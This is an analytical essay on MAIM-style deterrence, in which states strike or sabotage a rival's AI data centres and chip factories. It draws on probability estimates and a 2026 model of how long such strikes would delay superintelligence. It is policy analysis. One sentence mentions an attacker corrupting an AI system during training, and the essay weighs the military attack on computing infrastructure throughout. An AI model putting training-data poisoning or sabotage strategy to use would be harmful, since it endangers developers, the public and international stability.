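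The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that countries joining a moratorium be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. His proposal assumes that outsiders can recognise some level of progress in time to act, and that stopping a project at that level prevents smarter-than-human AI. The second assumption fails if the state behind the project buys more chips and tries again. Under a moratorium, the countries that make the chips could refuse to sell them, but MAIM includes no such refusal unless states add one.

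Delaney is unusual in giving probabilities. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

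He describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that such a delay occurs and American restraint follows. Both figures are one researcher's guesses, and he says he treats the steps as largely independent.

Delaney also considers the objection that American developers could carry on underground or across scattered sites. He answers that moving would take a lot of time and money, which might let China catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about any state that keeps racing anyway. If a developer spends a year fortifying its data centres, the threat has slowed it somewhat, even if nobody attacks.

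### A model of strikes on computing

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long destroying computing hardware would delay the United States or China in reaching a given goal, such as an AI that can outperform the best human AI researchers, or superintelligence. The model expresses this goal as an amount of effective compute, which combines the computing power a developer uses with the efficiency of its algorithms.

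The author takes expected growth in the world's computing power from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate each country's share and how that share is split between large and small sites. China starts with about 14% of the world total. The author lowers this to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming that the United States will partly close off imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. A model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project is used to estimate how fast algorithms improve with a given amount of computing power. The author runs the calculation with and without a strike, and the delay is the difference between the two dates for reaching the goal.

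The attacks come in three sizes, and the smallest has two versions.

| Scale | What the attacker destroys | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50–90% of the country's installed chips, once | Very small |
| Minimal, supply | Factories that make and package advanced chips | Nearly ten times longer at its peak, but much shorter for late strikes |
| Medium | Both at once | A similar peak, which falls off more slowly as the goal gets closer |
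| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new chips every month | The longest |

A single attack on data centres causes little delay because, under the growth formula above, new chips soon outnumber the ones destroyed. In the model, each new generation of chips is also faster than the last. Attacking chip factories as well lengthens the delay because a state that has just lost its installed chips depends much more on the factories.

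In the model, unlike in the growth formula, a strike also slows research, because developers have fewer chips for testing new algorithms. But computing power has diminishing returns. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the computing power available for it (an invented rule, simpler than the model's). A developer that loses half its chips still works at 71% of its old speed. Losing 90% cuts the speed to 32%, and losing 99% to 10%.

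This is why the maximal attack does so much more. If damage to the factories stops 90% of planned production, and the attacker then destroys 90% of the chips that are still made, only 1% of the planned new chips survive. But the attacker has to keep finding and hitting new data centres for as long as it wants the delay to last. The Allies kept bombing Leuna for a year, but they were already at war.

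The author estimates that attacks on computing hardware would delay AI development by roughly one to five years. This range summarises many scenarios and is not a statistical range, and the weakest attacks on data centres would presumably cause shorter delays. Strikes in the last year before superintelligence did not produce a delay of more than three years in any scenario, even with continued attacks.

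### Pooling the surviving chips

The strongest defence in the model is for the government to give most of the chips that survive an attack to the country's leading AI project and use them only for research. This requires no new hardware, because a country's AI chips normally belong to many companies, which use a lot of them to serve customers. The model assumes that the project receives 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of all later additions, and that it had previously used 37% of its most advanced computing power to serve customers.

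Suppose the leading project owns 20% of the country's AI chips and uses 63% of them for research, so its research uses 12.6% of the national total. If an attack destroys the same share of every company's chips, the project has the following amounts left for research, as percentages of the country's original computing power.

| Share destroyed | Without pooling | With pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 90% |
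| 50% | 6.3% | 45% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4.5% |

With pooling, the attacker would have to destroy about 86% of the country's chips before the project had less computing power for research than it started with. If the attacker destroyed 90%, the project would still have more than two-thirds of its original research capacity.

An attack on chip factories alone could leave the project better off. It destroys no installed chips, so pooling the country's chips in response would immediately give the project about seven times as much computing power for research. If national capacity was tripling every year, the project would have needed about 21 months to grow that much without pooling. If production halted for less time than that and deliveries then resumed where they had left off, the project would always have at least as much computing power as it would have had without the attack.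 In the model's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan alarms Washington into pooling its chips, which speeds up the American project the blockade was meant to slow.

Pooling the surviving chips would be harder in practice than in theory. Banks, hospitals and armed forces would lose services they rely on, and companies might fight the order in court. If the attacker had destroyed the biggest sites, the remaining chips would be scattered among smaller and perhaps older ones. That would hinder a single large training run more than it would hinder research, which involves many smaller experiments.

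Whether pooling cancels the delay also depends on what the government would have done without an attack. The author expects that the same fears that lead one state to consider a strike will lead the other to take control of its AI industry. If the government was about to pool its chips anyway, the 9% in the third row should be compared with the 90% in the first. The strike would then have reduced the project's research capacity by nine-tenths, and pooling would have offset none of that loss.

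### What the model leaves open

The model assumes that the attacker destroys a given share of the chips. Its author thinks the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons, some of them more than once. The model therefore doesn't account for Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether attacks would work at all.

Several other assumptions probably make the modelled delay too short. The forecast assumes computing power will grow rapidly for years, though the author expects shortages of electricity and chips to slow it eventually. By the growth formula, when growth is slower, losing the same share of chips causes a longer delay.

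The model also assumes that the state under attack keeps racing and spends whatever it must to keep construction on schedule. According to the paper, attacks would probably frighten investors and insurers away from new data centres, so the government might have to pay for them. The attacks in the Gulf have so far had a mixed effect on investment there. A state might also negotiate or give up, as Syria may have done after Al Kibar, and the model cannot predict this.

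The assumptions about software are the hardest to judge. The model assumes that efficiency improvements help large and small projects equally. If large training runs gain most, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a project with few chips left would fall further behind than the model predicts.

The three-year ceiling also depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms so quickly that the project needs far fewer chips. Without one, a state that had lost its chips would have to wait for new hardware, and the delay could exceed three years. But rivals would then have less reason to attack, because the leading state would be less likely to gain an overwhelming advantage.

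The model covers only computing hardware. Delaney mentions that an attacker might corrupt an AI system during training, or merely claim to have done so. The developer might then be unable to trust the system with military work before checking or retraining it. Nobody has estimated how long that would take.

### Striking early or striking late

An attack on chip production delays a project most when many of the chips it needs do not yet exist. Suppose again that computing power triples every year, and that reaching the goal takes all the chips a country will have on the day it succeeds. Two years before that day, factories have yet to make 89% of those chips. The share falls to 67% one year before and 42% six months before. One month before, only 9% are left to make, so closing every factory would hardly matter.

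By then the attacker would have to hit data centres directly. A strike shortly before the state reaches its goal delays the project more than one years earlier, because the state has less time to outgrow the loss. But the delay would still be short unless the attacker kept striking.

The evidence that might justify an attack is weakest early on, when an attack would cause the most delay. Two years before superintelligence, a government would have to act on forecasts about a technology nobody has built. Kreps and Fuhrmann's paradox about early strikes on nuclear facilities is similar, but governments at least knew what a reactor could produce. With AI, they could lose goodwill built over years, and perhaps start a war, to stop a project that would have failed anyway. The Allies attacked Germany's heavy water supply for more than a year after Germany had given up on a bomb.

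Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all of their own research, as a trigger for sabotage. A recursion would be clearer evidence than a forecast, but by the time it began, attacks on chip factories would probably have lost much of their effect. Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with David Abecassis of MIRI about whether there would be time for any attack. Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months to years. They add that if the recursion does prove too late a trigger, the inspections they recommend could help states enforce an earlier limit.

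An earlier limit would be harder to define. Wildeford and Delaney expect a leading state to advance in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to start a war over. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could match people at a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that AGI's arrival might be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe.

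### Would the threat of a delay deter anyone?

Deterrence works if the leading state holds back and nobody has to attack. Because the threat is one of delay, its strength depends on how long the delay would last. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that it may not be much of a threat. They reason that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Abecassis similarly thinks that the damage would be too small to stop a determined government. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report both arguments, reply that few governments would race regardless of the consequences, and that escalating step by step would show a rival how seriously others took the matter.

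A delay of a year or two would fall far short of a permanent ban, but it could still deter the leading country if it was longer than that country's lead. In their article, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A strike that delayed the American project by a year and left China's untouched would put China six months ahead. An American government that expected this would have good reason to slow down. If its lead was three years, the same strike would leave it two years ahead, and it might decide to accept the loss.

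A state six months behind has less reason to attack because, as Delaney notes, it might expect to catch up by its own efforts or by stealing the leader's model. A state that is years behind has the strongest motive, but it would need to cause a much longer delay. A recursion could change this if six months of automated research produced an enormous gap in capability, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise it so heavily.

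The threat would also be far from mutual at present. The 2026 model's author thinks a pre-emptive Chinese strike on American computing would be almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, and those sites are far from Chinese territory. China also depends so heavily on imported chips that attacking the shared supply would badly damage its own AI industry. An American strike would be easier but still extremely hard. A weaker AI power such as Russia has less to lose, and Delaney thinks it might have more reason than China to attempt sabotage.

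States can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Beijing might reasonably prefer some risk of American dominance to a nuclear response. Smaller cyberattacks or economic pressure would be less dangerous and might make a government cautious, but their effect on AI progress is even less certain than bombing's.

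### What the time could be used for

Braut-Hegghammer's question about strikes on nuclear facilities, "to what end?", is harder to answer for AI. Supporters of MAIM want time to agree on ways of inspecting data centres and to learn how to keep very capable AI under control. Delaney calculates the value of the delay by multiplying the chance that researchers would make superintelligence safe during it by the value of a future that China and the United States share. Someone who thinks a few extra years would make little difference to safety has little reason to risk a war for them.

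He is describing a slowdown that both governments have negotiated. According to the 2026 model, time gained by bombing would be much less useful. A state that had lost its data centres would probably move what was left into protected sites under military control. Outside researchers would see less of the work, and the government would want AI that could defeat the next attack. It would also have less reason to treat the attacker generously if it won the race. Iran's treatment of inspectors since June 2025 suggests that the loss of outside scrutiny is a realistic worry, although Iraq accepted intrusive inspections after a much heavier defeat in 1991.

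Even discussing such attacks has caused anger. CNAS recommended in August 2026 that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* made this sound like a call for air strikes, though the passages it quotes describe missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in a Chinese state-run newspaper, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the ideas could become official American policy. The editorial is weak evidence of what China's leaders think, but it counts somewhat against Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that governments will come to see sabotaging a dangerous AI project as self-defence.

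Supporters of strikes hope to gain time for inspections, which would require Chinese and American officials to talk to each other. According to CNAS, the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The leaders agreed to this without an attack on a data centre in either country, and an attack could easily close the channel.
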